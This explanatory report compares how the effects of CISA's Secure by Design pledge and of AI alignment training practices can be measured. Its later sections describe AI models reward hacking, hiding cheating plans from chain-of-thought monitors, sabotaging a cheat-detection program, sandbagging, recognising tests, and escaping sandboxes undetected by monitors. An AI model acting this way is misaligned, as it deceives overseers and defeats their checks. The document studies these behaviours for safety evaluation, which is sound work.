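In August 2026, CISA published a review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025). The agency wanted a baseline from before AI-enabled vulnerability discovery became widespread, according to *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026). CISA analyzed the CWE labels on published CVEs and the entries on its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

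The review's most quoted finding is that 41.5 percent of the entries on the list are "stubborn weaknesses", a term from MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CWE labels. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, explains that these are flaw types that have appeared in MITRE's annual Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, instead applies the percentage to "unforgivable" flaws, MITRE's 2007 term for well-documented mistakes that are trivial to exploit. Zorz is probably right, because Zorz separately reports that three of today's ten most common CWEs would have qualified as unforgivable.

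CISA attributed the persistence of these flaws to organizational culture and poor adoption of secure by design, rather than to technical difficulty. The agency had promoted secure by design for more than three years and was still telling manufacturers to eliminate common vulnerability classes and publish roadmaps for the rest.

The 41.5 percent figure doesn't show whether software was getting better or worse. It would also change slowly if software improved, because the list keeps its old entries. Lagonsin reports 1,484 entries, of which about 616 would be stubborn weaknesses. If CISA then added 250 entries and only 20 percent of them were of this kind, the overall share would fall only to 38.4 percent, even though the share among new entries had roughly halved.

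Customers also had little time to install whatever the signers had improved. The pledge began seven months into the period that CISA reviewed, and the launch signers' year ended less than five months before the period closed.

### Memory safety in the 2025 Top 25

MITRE ranks flaw types by how often they appear in recent CVEs and how severe those CVEs are. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script in a web page that other people view, ranked first on its 2025 list. Out-of-bounds writes, the type that includes the ALEXANDRA overflow, fell from second place in 2024 to fifth. Use after free rose from eighth to seventh, and three specific kinds of buffer overflow joined the list.

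These changes are poor evidence of a trend in either direction. The three new entries probably reflect more specific labeling. A ranking also shows only how memory safety vulnerabilities compare with other types, not whether their number fell.

The ranking of flaw types depends heavily on who publishes CVEs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that memory safety vulnerabilities made up 17.3 percent of all CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026. Among CVEs affecting 13 large American organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, the share was 36.3 percent. Those organizations make operating systems, browsers and network software, much of it in C and C++. Before April 2026, about a third of the CVEs affecting other non-Chinese makers came from three issuers that specialize in small web applications and plugins for WordPress, a program for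 building websites. These issuers mostly record injection flaws. If they publish more records, memory safety flaws will drop in the ranking even if nobody replaces any C++ code.

Memory safety vulnerabilities rank much higher than cross-site scripting on the known-exploited list. Sachin Kode of the security company ArmorCode told Lagonsin that attackers favor flaws that let them run their own code or take over a system, and that cross-site scripting is near the bottom of what they exploit. This supports CISA's decision to concentrate on memory safety, but it is not evidence that the campaign reduced these flaws.

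### More than 100,000 CVEs in 2026

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The tracking site CVE.ICU recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Many of the flaws were old, so the surge doesn't mean software makers suddenly became careless.

Trackers disagree about how much exploitation grew:

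- VulnCheck says the share of CVEs that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. If so, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total.
- Google's count works out to about 212 for a full year at the January-to-August pace, 67 percent more than in 2025.
- Cisco's research unit, Talos, found that additions to CISA's list rose 37 percent while published CVEs rose 105 percent, as Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports.

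The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also mislead. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding flaws. Participants' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The share of participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The falling share would have suggested that the participants' software had greatly improved, although total disclosures would have suggested that it was getting worse.

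Mosk thinks there was a real benefit because the decline was concentrated in flaws that attackers were already using when the maker disclosed them. This suggests that defenders were finding some flaws before attackers did. Reaching that conclusion required a comparison group and several measures, and a single industry-wide count would not have been enough.

### Why the counts cannot grade the campaigns

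A company that keeps the pledge may look less secure, because one of the pledge's goals is to publish more complete vulnerability records. For example, Microsoft's total rose when it decided to issue CVEs for cloud flaws that it fixes itself, but this change added no flaws to its products. The CVE program has also let more organizations issue records. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows published and exploited vulnerabilities side by side but does not divide one by the other.

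Old products stay in use long after their makers improve the new ones. In its review, CISA named unsupported technology as a significant contributor to intrusions. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined flaws with recorded evidence of exploitation. Where that evidence came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days, and a quarter of the gaps exceeded 3.6 years. A company that stopped creating new vulnerabilities in 2024 could therefore keep appearing on the known-exploited list for years.

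Those gaps are uncertain because most of the dates are only the day a catalog listed the flaw. Of 3,756 exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when someone listed or imported a large batch. CISA, for example, listed 287 vulnerabilities on its catalog's first day in November 2021. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as an actual attack, an error that produced 40 percent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

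The list also depends on what attackers do and what defenders notice. *Ties at the Top* (2026) warns that a flaw's absence from the list does not mean that nobody has exploited it. Google found that 14 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited in early 2026 affected security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, which attackers can reach from the internet. If one maker removes its memory safety vulnerabilities, attackers may switch to command injection or to another maker's product. The total number of exploited flaws might then stay the same even though the first maker's customers are safer.

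### The White House on measuring software

The White House had described the measurement problem before the pledge began. *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024), a report from the Office of the National Cyber Director that Stroustrup criticized for its treatment of C++, has a long section on why nobody can reliably quantify software security. The section draws on a 2016 workshop at NIST.

Software security is hard to measure partly because programs have no common structure. Engineers can test two steel beams in the same way, but a browser and a payroll system differ so much that a good score for one may mean little for the other. Complex software also behaves unpredictably and does not necessarily follow standard probability distributions, so testers cannot safely generalize from the conditions they tried. Analysts can also only use what they can count, and the number of known vulnerabilities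 may not reveal much about future ones.

ONCD's example was Log4Shell, a severe flaw that researchers discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a library programs use to keep logs. Organizations around the world had to find out whether they were exposed, and they had no advance warning from any existing score. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, so they couldn't have found the problem even with a perfect measure of memory safety.

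ONCD connected measurement to the lemons problem, arguing that customers don't demand better software because they don't know how to measure its quality. It asked researchers to develop a measure rather than proposing one itself, and suggested starting with open-source software, whose code anyone can examine.

### Healey's indicators

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cybersecurity at the White House, thinks policymakers can make progress with rougher measurements. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (2024), he compares the task to managing an economy, where a central banker can act on the direction of inflation without knowing the exact rate.

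Healey wants officials to choose indicators, plot their past values, and say in advance how they expect a policy to change the trend. They might predict a sudden drop, a gradual decline, or just slower growth. Without a prediction, supporters can interpret almost any result as success. The pledge asked signers for "measurable" progress but did not say how much would count as success.

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, applied this approach to existing data:

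| What they measured | Sign that defenders are gaining | Evidence by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Defenders detect intruders sooner | The typical time fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Vulnerability | More programs have no obvious flaws | Scanned applications without a major web flaw rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent |
| Consequence | Incidents become rarer and cheaper | Companies reported 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, with median losses 15.2 times as high |

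For software, they would also expect no single class of vulnerability to dominate and the average age of exploited flaws to fall. The first measure suits a memory-safety campaign well. Google's own data show this kind of change in Android, but one company's product doesn't represent the whole industry.

The scanning figures come from Veracode, which tests applications for its customers, and companies that pay for security testing may be more careful than others. The improvement also began before CISA's campaign. The flaws are mainly in web applications, so the figures are weak evidence about old C++ code.

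Faster exploitation has become harder to interpret. Healey and Jain treated it as a good sign because it suggested that attackers could no longer rely on old flaws. Google's researchers now think attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly build attacks on anyone who has not installed them. If AI makes fast attacks easier, faster exploitation no longer means that attackers are under pressure.

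Aspen Digital reports in a later article, using the same framework, that exploited vulnerabilities are flat or decreasing. The CISA and Google figures for 2025 and 2026 contradict this. Aspen Digital also reports that the share of applications with flaws left unfixed for more than a year rose from 42 to 49 percent.

Healey acknowledges that such charts show only correlation. Even if every indicator had improved after May 2024, the pledge might not have contributed.

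### How to estimate the pledge's effect

A researcher could compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the signing date. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Estimated effect = (change among signers) − (change among non-signers)

Subtracting the non-signers' change from the signers' change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new hacking tool. Mosk used this method to compare Glasswing participants with Chinese firms.

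Outsiders should do the measuring, since signers could choose what to publish and only ten companies appeared on CISA's progress page. A researcher could buy each product, record its default settings, and pay testers to attack it for the same number of hours without telling them which makers had signed. Public CVE records would show whether signers had become more likely to label root causes. The researcher could also count exploited vulnerabilities, but only those in versions released after signing.

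Exploited flaws are too rare to be the main measure of the pledge's effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that signers' products had 60 exploited flaws in the year before the pledge, and that the pledge reduced the expected number by 20 percent, to 48. Even if the pledge had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop of at least 12 about one time in seven.

The comparison companies would have to resemble the signers in size, products and past security record. Since many signers sell security products, a firewall maker should be matched with another firewall maker. Companies that joined later could serve as a comparison group for the 68 launch signers until they joined, because both groups were willing to sign. Saved copies of CISA's list would show roughly when each company joined.

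The main comparison should end in February 2026 because signers such as Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March as Glasswing participants. The researcher should also repeat the analysis without Microsoft, which was overhauling its security for other reasons.

Mosk's results suggest that comparing signers with non-signers could also overstate the pledge's effect. After the launch, outside researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing participants' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other makers' code. If the pledge made signers' products harder to break, researchers and attackers might similarly turn to non-signers' products, making the non-signers' numbers worse. Paying testers to spend equal time on every product would avoid this problem.

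### An invented example of self-selection

The most serious difficulty is that companies chose whether to sign the pledge. Suppose there are 100 software makers, half careful and half careless. Outside testers find 10 serious flaws in each careful maker's product before the pledge and 6 a year later, because these companies were already improving. They find 20 in each careless maker's product both times. The pledge has no effect on anyone, but 40 careful makers and 10 careless ones sign it.

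| Invented data | Average flaws before | Average flaws after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 signers | 12.0 | 8.8 | −3.2 |
| 50 non-signers | 18.0 | 17.2 | −0.8 |

The true effect of the pledge is zero, but after a year signers have about half as many flaws as non-signers, and CISA could truthfully say that signers' flaws had fallen by 27 percent. A difference-in-differences estimate is closer to the true effect but still shows the pledge removing 2.4 flaws per product (3.2 − 0.8).

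The method fails here because it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. A researcher can check this assumption by repeating the comparison as if the pledge had begun a year earlier. If careful makers had also improved by 4 flaws in that earlier year, the comparison would show the same 2.4-flaw "effect" before anyone had signed. Comparing careful signers only with careful non-signers would give the right answer, but a researcher would have to infer which companies are careful from their past behavior.

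Mosk repeated the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier and found no effect, which makes the Glasswing result more believable. Glasswing also had a better natural comparison group than CISA's pledge, because Anthropic's rules barred Chinese firms from joining whether or not they wanted to. CISA did not bar any software maker from its pledge in this way, so a study of the pledge would be less certain even with excellent data.

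### The nearest existing study

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that estimates the pledge's effect on software security. The closest work concerns Common Criteria, an international system in which laboratories certify the security of products. *sec-certs* (2023) matched certified products with public vulnerability records and found that, for most types of requirement it examined, products meeting stricter requirements tended to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

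Common Criteria involves much more outside checking than the pledge did, but product makers pay the laboratories that do the checking, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. The finding may also reflect self-selection, since companies with safer products may be more willing to seek strict certification, rather than certification making products safer.

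## Alignment training practices judged by the same questions

Software security researchers agree on what a flaw is, even though they struggle to count flaws. There is no agreed measure of scheming, and the training practices meant to prevent it are only a few years old. Developers have published experiments on at least three of these practices: not training a model's written reasoning directly, training the model on explicit rules against covert action, and changing what training teaches it about cheating. The same questions apply to them as to memory safety: what each practice costs, who benefits, whether an outsider can check it, and who has adopted it.

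### Leaving the written reasoning alone

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It often reveals why a model did something, so developers have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehavior. To keep the chain of thought informative, developers score what the model does and not its reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

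*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) describes a model that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI were training to write programs graded by automated tests. The model found two ways to pass the tests without solving the problems, a kind of cheating called reward hacking. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent of these cheats, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only its actions.

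The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward, so the model lost points when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With more, it went back to cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor could detect little of it.

Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers to accept a "monitorability tax" by not putting strong pressure on the reasoning, even when that pressure would improve the model in the short term. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the whole tax, but another OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), identified one part of it. A developer can often get similar ability and more informative reasoning by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, but each answer then uses more computing power.

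Other drawbacks are less visible. Unedited reasoning may contain false or offensive statements that a company would not want customers to read. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users if the text was to remain useful for monitoring. It also decided to hide the raw text from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

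A developer that can see why its model cheats gets much of the benefit itself, because it can repair the faulty tests and sell a better product. But, as with insecure software, people outside the company would bear much of the harm if a model learned to hide dangerous plans.

An outsider can hardly check this practice. Reasoning with no sign of bad intentions could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned to leave such signs out. An outsider would need the developer's training records to tell which, and even those might mislead, because training can accidentally influence the reasoning if the program that grades the answers is also given the reasoning.

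*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Korbak, Balesni and about 40 co-authors, asked developers to measure how informative their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper is good evidence that researchers at competing companies agree on the problem, but it did not commit their employers to anything. OpenAI is the clearest adopter, since it announced the practice with o1.

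### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A developer could follow the practice perfectly and still lose most of its benefit if models stop needing to write their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests models before their release, has been tracking this. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 interviews with experts from developers, governments, universities and nonprofits to examine how oversight of AI was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

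In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems earlier models solved would take a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

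Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Models that can do this on request may not do it unprompted, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

If models learn to reason without writing out their steps, just by becoming more capable, a developer that wanted to stop the trend and keep the written reasoning informative might have to give up some capability as well as a tempting kind of reward.

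Developers cannot simply watch what models do instead. AISI told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an enclosed test system that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded undetected, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. These figures look worse than they are. 凤凰网 reports that AISI's calculation left out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so only about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

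AISI still considers monitoring useful, but its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Rules against covert action

Another approach is to teach the model directly not to act covertly. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They wrote a short set of rules requiring the model to take no covert actions, to volunteer its reasoning and intentions to people, and to report conflicts between its instructions instead of secretly resolving them.

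In the first stage of training, the researchers collected examples in which a model read the rules, reasoned about how they applied, and acted accordingly. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and actions. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the rules in new situations.

They measured the result on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 simulated situations. In one, a model taking a chemistry test found a document saying the company would not release it if it scored above 50 percent. The model acted covertly if it deliberately gave wrong answers and did not admit doing so.

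| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The thirtyfold reduction is impressive, and it carried over to situations outside the model's training. But some covert actions remained, and the training only partly worked on models that the researchers had deliberately given hidden goals. The researchers designed the situations to tempt o3, so the starting rates don't estimate how often it misbehaved for customers.

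The most serious doubt is whether the models behaved better or just recognized the tests. Their written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they removed it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

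An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test and does so 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If *a* is the share of tests it recognizes, then:

Measured rate = (1 − *a*) × 20%

A model that recognizes 35 percent of the tests will have a measured rate of 13 percent. If training only raises that share to 98 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.4 percent, the same improvement as o3's, while the model's behavior outside tests stays the same. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that o3 recognized close to 98 percent of the tests. But researchers cannot rule it out from the measured rates alone, and they could investigate it only because o3 still wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested.

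The training is also in tension with the advice to leave a model's reasoning alone, because its first stage teaches the model what to write when it reasons about rules. A model might learn to recite the rules without following them. Developers who want both practices would have to decide how much they can shape the reasoning before it stops being good evidence about the model.

OpenAI and Apollo do not appear to have published how much computing time this training would take, or how much performance would be lost, if it became a standard part of developing a commercial model. Writing a page of rules takes little effort, but building varied situations and checking that the model remains useful takes skilled staff. If the improvement is real, the developer gains a model that customers can trust with longer tasks. The experiment used research versions of o3 and o4-mini, so the paper is not evidence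 that any company had adopted the training for its products.

Outsiders can repeat the tests on any model they can use, but they could not check compliance with a rule about scoring this way. Without access to the model's raw reasoning, they can't tell how often it mentioned a possible test.

### Keeping cheating from spreading

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once it learned to cheat, the model also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and sabotaged safety work. When asked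 to help write a program that would detect cheating, it deliberately weakened the program 12 percent of the time.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it still misbehaved as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. A company that tested only conversations might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

The researchers found three remedies that worked. They could prevent the cheating, use more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks. The explanation they favor is that a model learns it is the kind of system that breaks rules only when it cheats against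 its instructions.

This is probably the cheapest alignment training practice with good evidence behind it. Anthropic did not publish a cost, but a developer mainly has to change some of the text that accompanies its training tasks, rather than find every flaw in thousands of automated tests. The model will still have practiced cheating, so the remedy works better as a backup to good tests than as a substitute for them.

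Anthropic said it had started using inoculation prompting when training Claude, its commercial model. The company benefits directly from the practice, because customers do not want programs that only appear to work. Outsiders cannot see the training prompts, so Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that it uses the technique.

The researchers in this experiment gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks, so the severity of the misbehavior may not be typical. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training again went on to more serious misbehavior.

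| Practice | Best measured result | Published cost | What outsiders can check | Clearest adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving written reasoning out of the scoring | Monitor caught 95% of two cheats with the reasoning, 60% without | No overall figure | Almost nothing without training records | OpenAI |
| Training on rules against covert action | o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4% | None | Behavior, if the model does not recognize the tests | None, beyond research models |
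| Permitting cheating during training | Wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90% | None, but probably low | Later behavior, but not the training text | Anthropic |

### Deliberately worse work

The hardest misbehavior to measure may be work that is slightly worse than the model could have done. Suppose a model quietly puts less effort into safety research than into other work. It still produces plausible results, and no one can tell from a single failure whether it could have done better.

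To detect this, a developer could write two versions of each programming task that differ only in whether the stated purpose is safety research or an ordinary product. The model might, for example, complete 20 percent of the tasks in the safety version and 30 percent in the product version.

A developer that looked only at the safety tasks would probably mistake a score of 20 percent for ordinary performance on hard tasks, because the model fails most items in either version. It could detect the misbehavior only by comparing scores on the two versions, and only if they are equally hard.

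The comparison also needs a lot of data. A researcher would need about 290 independent items in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Items from the same task are not fully independent, so the actual number would be higher. Few customers could run such a test, and most would have no reason to think they should.

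A monitor might not help much either, because work that a model deliberately left unfinished looks like an honest failure unless the model writes down that it held back.

An open refusal would do less harm than hidden underperformance, because a developer that relies on AI for safety research needs to know when it is getting less than the model's best work, whatever the reason.

Models' own accounts of their conduct are unreliable. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. AISI also found in December that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

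### Gray Swan's scoreboard

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often each of 20 models cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data.

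| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. According to InternetUA, openly released models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse.

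Here an outside evaluator appeared even though there was no pledge, whereas CISA's pledge never had one. A company choosing a model to run its software can now see that one option cheats about 80 times as often as another. Buyers in a lemons market lack this kind of information. Developers also have a reason to care about their rank, because customers lose money when an agent makes an unfinished job look finished.

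The scoreboard measures results but does not show which training practices produced them. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the developer alone does not predict the score. Keeping the scenarios private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also means that outsiders, including Gray Swan's customers and competitors, cannot judge whether the test is fair and have to take some of its method on trust.

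Cheating is also easier to catch than scheming, because a tester can compare what an agent did with what the task required. A low cheating score does not show how a model behaves when it is trying to conceal something or when it picks up signs that it is being tested. Because this test counts only cheating, customers cannot learn from GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent result whether the model ever deliberately underperforms.

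### Promises to governments

Governments have tried several ways to influence AI developers, but none requires any of these three practices. The first large attempt was a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at once. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and publish information about their limitations.

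*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed about 76 percent of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

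The average score was 52 percent, or 54 percent in the published version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 percent, and Apple scored 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 52 percent average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio. Without the four indicators on that subject, the average falls to about 46 percent.

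A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a firm may have good security that it does not describe. The study therefore measured how much companies disclosed, much as the progress reports did for CISA's pledge. Wang and colleagues criticized the White House for not creating a way to monitor the commitments, and said it was still uncertain whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

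The scores also reflect differences between the companies. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 39 percent for the others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers did better because the promises suited what they were already doing.

None of the 30 indicators specifies a training practice. The closest is whether a company advances AI safety research, which is so broad that a company could meet it without changing how it trains its models.

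At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some that had made the first set of promises, made a second set. They included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks were intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists more signers by February 2025.

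This was a much stronger promise than anything in the Secure by Design pledge, but each company set its own thresholds. The text mentions "modifying system behaviours" as one way to reduce risk but does not say how to train a model. The record of earlier promises was also discouraging. As Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts, four developers had agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let the government test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that three had not yet done so.

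### The European code

The European Union has come closest to naming a training practice. Its AI Act places legal duties on the makers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork than companies that prove it another way.

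The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "appropriate" safety measures and gives examples. One is to filter out training data that might give a model bad tendencies, including "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" (written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer). Another is to adjust a model so that it refuses certain requests. A company can comply without using any of these examples, and none of them is to leave written reasoning out of the scoring.

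Several other parts of the code bear on whether anyone could check a training practice:

- Before release, a signer must give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of how it trained the model and how the method differs from that of its other models.
- It must describe its safety measures and their limitations. The code's example is that training on examples of bad behavior may make later bad behavior harder to identify, which is close to what Baker and colleagues found.
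- It must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, to that model's chains of thought where they exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models that are about as safe as one already assessed.
- It cannot normally delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days.

This access could let an evaluator study whether a model identifies a prompt as a possible test, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The evaluator still would not see how the developer scored the model's reasoning during training. The AI Office might learn that from the developer's description, if a "high-level" description turns out to include such details.

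Samwald and colleagues also wrote that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. Once regulators and leading companies regard a practice as normal, it could therefore become expected without any amendment to the code. But the code also allows alternatives that work equally well, and without a trusted measure of scheming, it would be hard to show that one practice works as well as another.

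The code's signers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list, but the AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe whether or not they sign. The Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Four months of enforcement is too short to show how strictly the Commission will interpret the code.

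Britain has chosen a gentler approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI offered to work with developers on shared practices that might later become formal technical standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that none of these arrangements required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had pushed back pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay in favor of slowing AI development.

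Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision to pause pretraining. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing if its rivals kept working at the same speed. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the post, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

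The delay shows that a developer will sometimes make sacrifices for safety voluntarily. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a theft of its model would hurt the company and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

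The AI Futures Project, a research group, doubts that slowing development in one country would be enough. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei’s essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

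Six weeks is one of the few published figures for what a developer has given up for alignment, but it also covers security and is not broken down by training practice. It is also hard to verify, because outsiders will see when Anthropic releases the model but not when it would otherwise have started training it.
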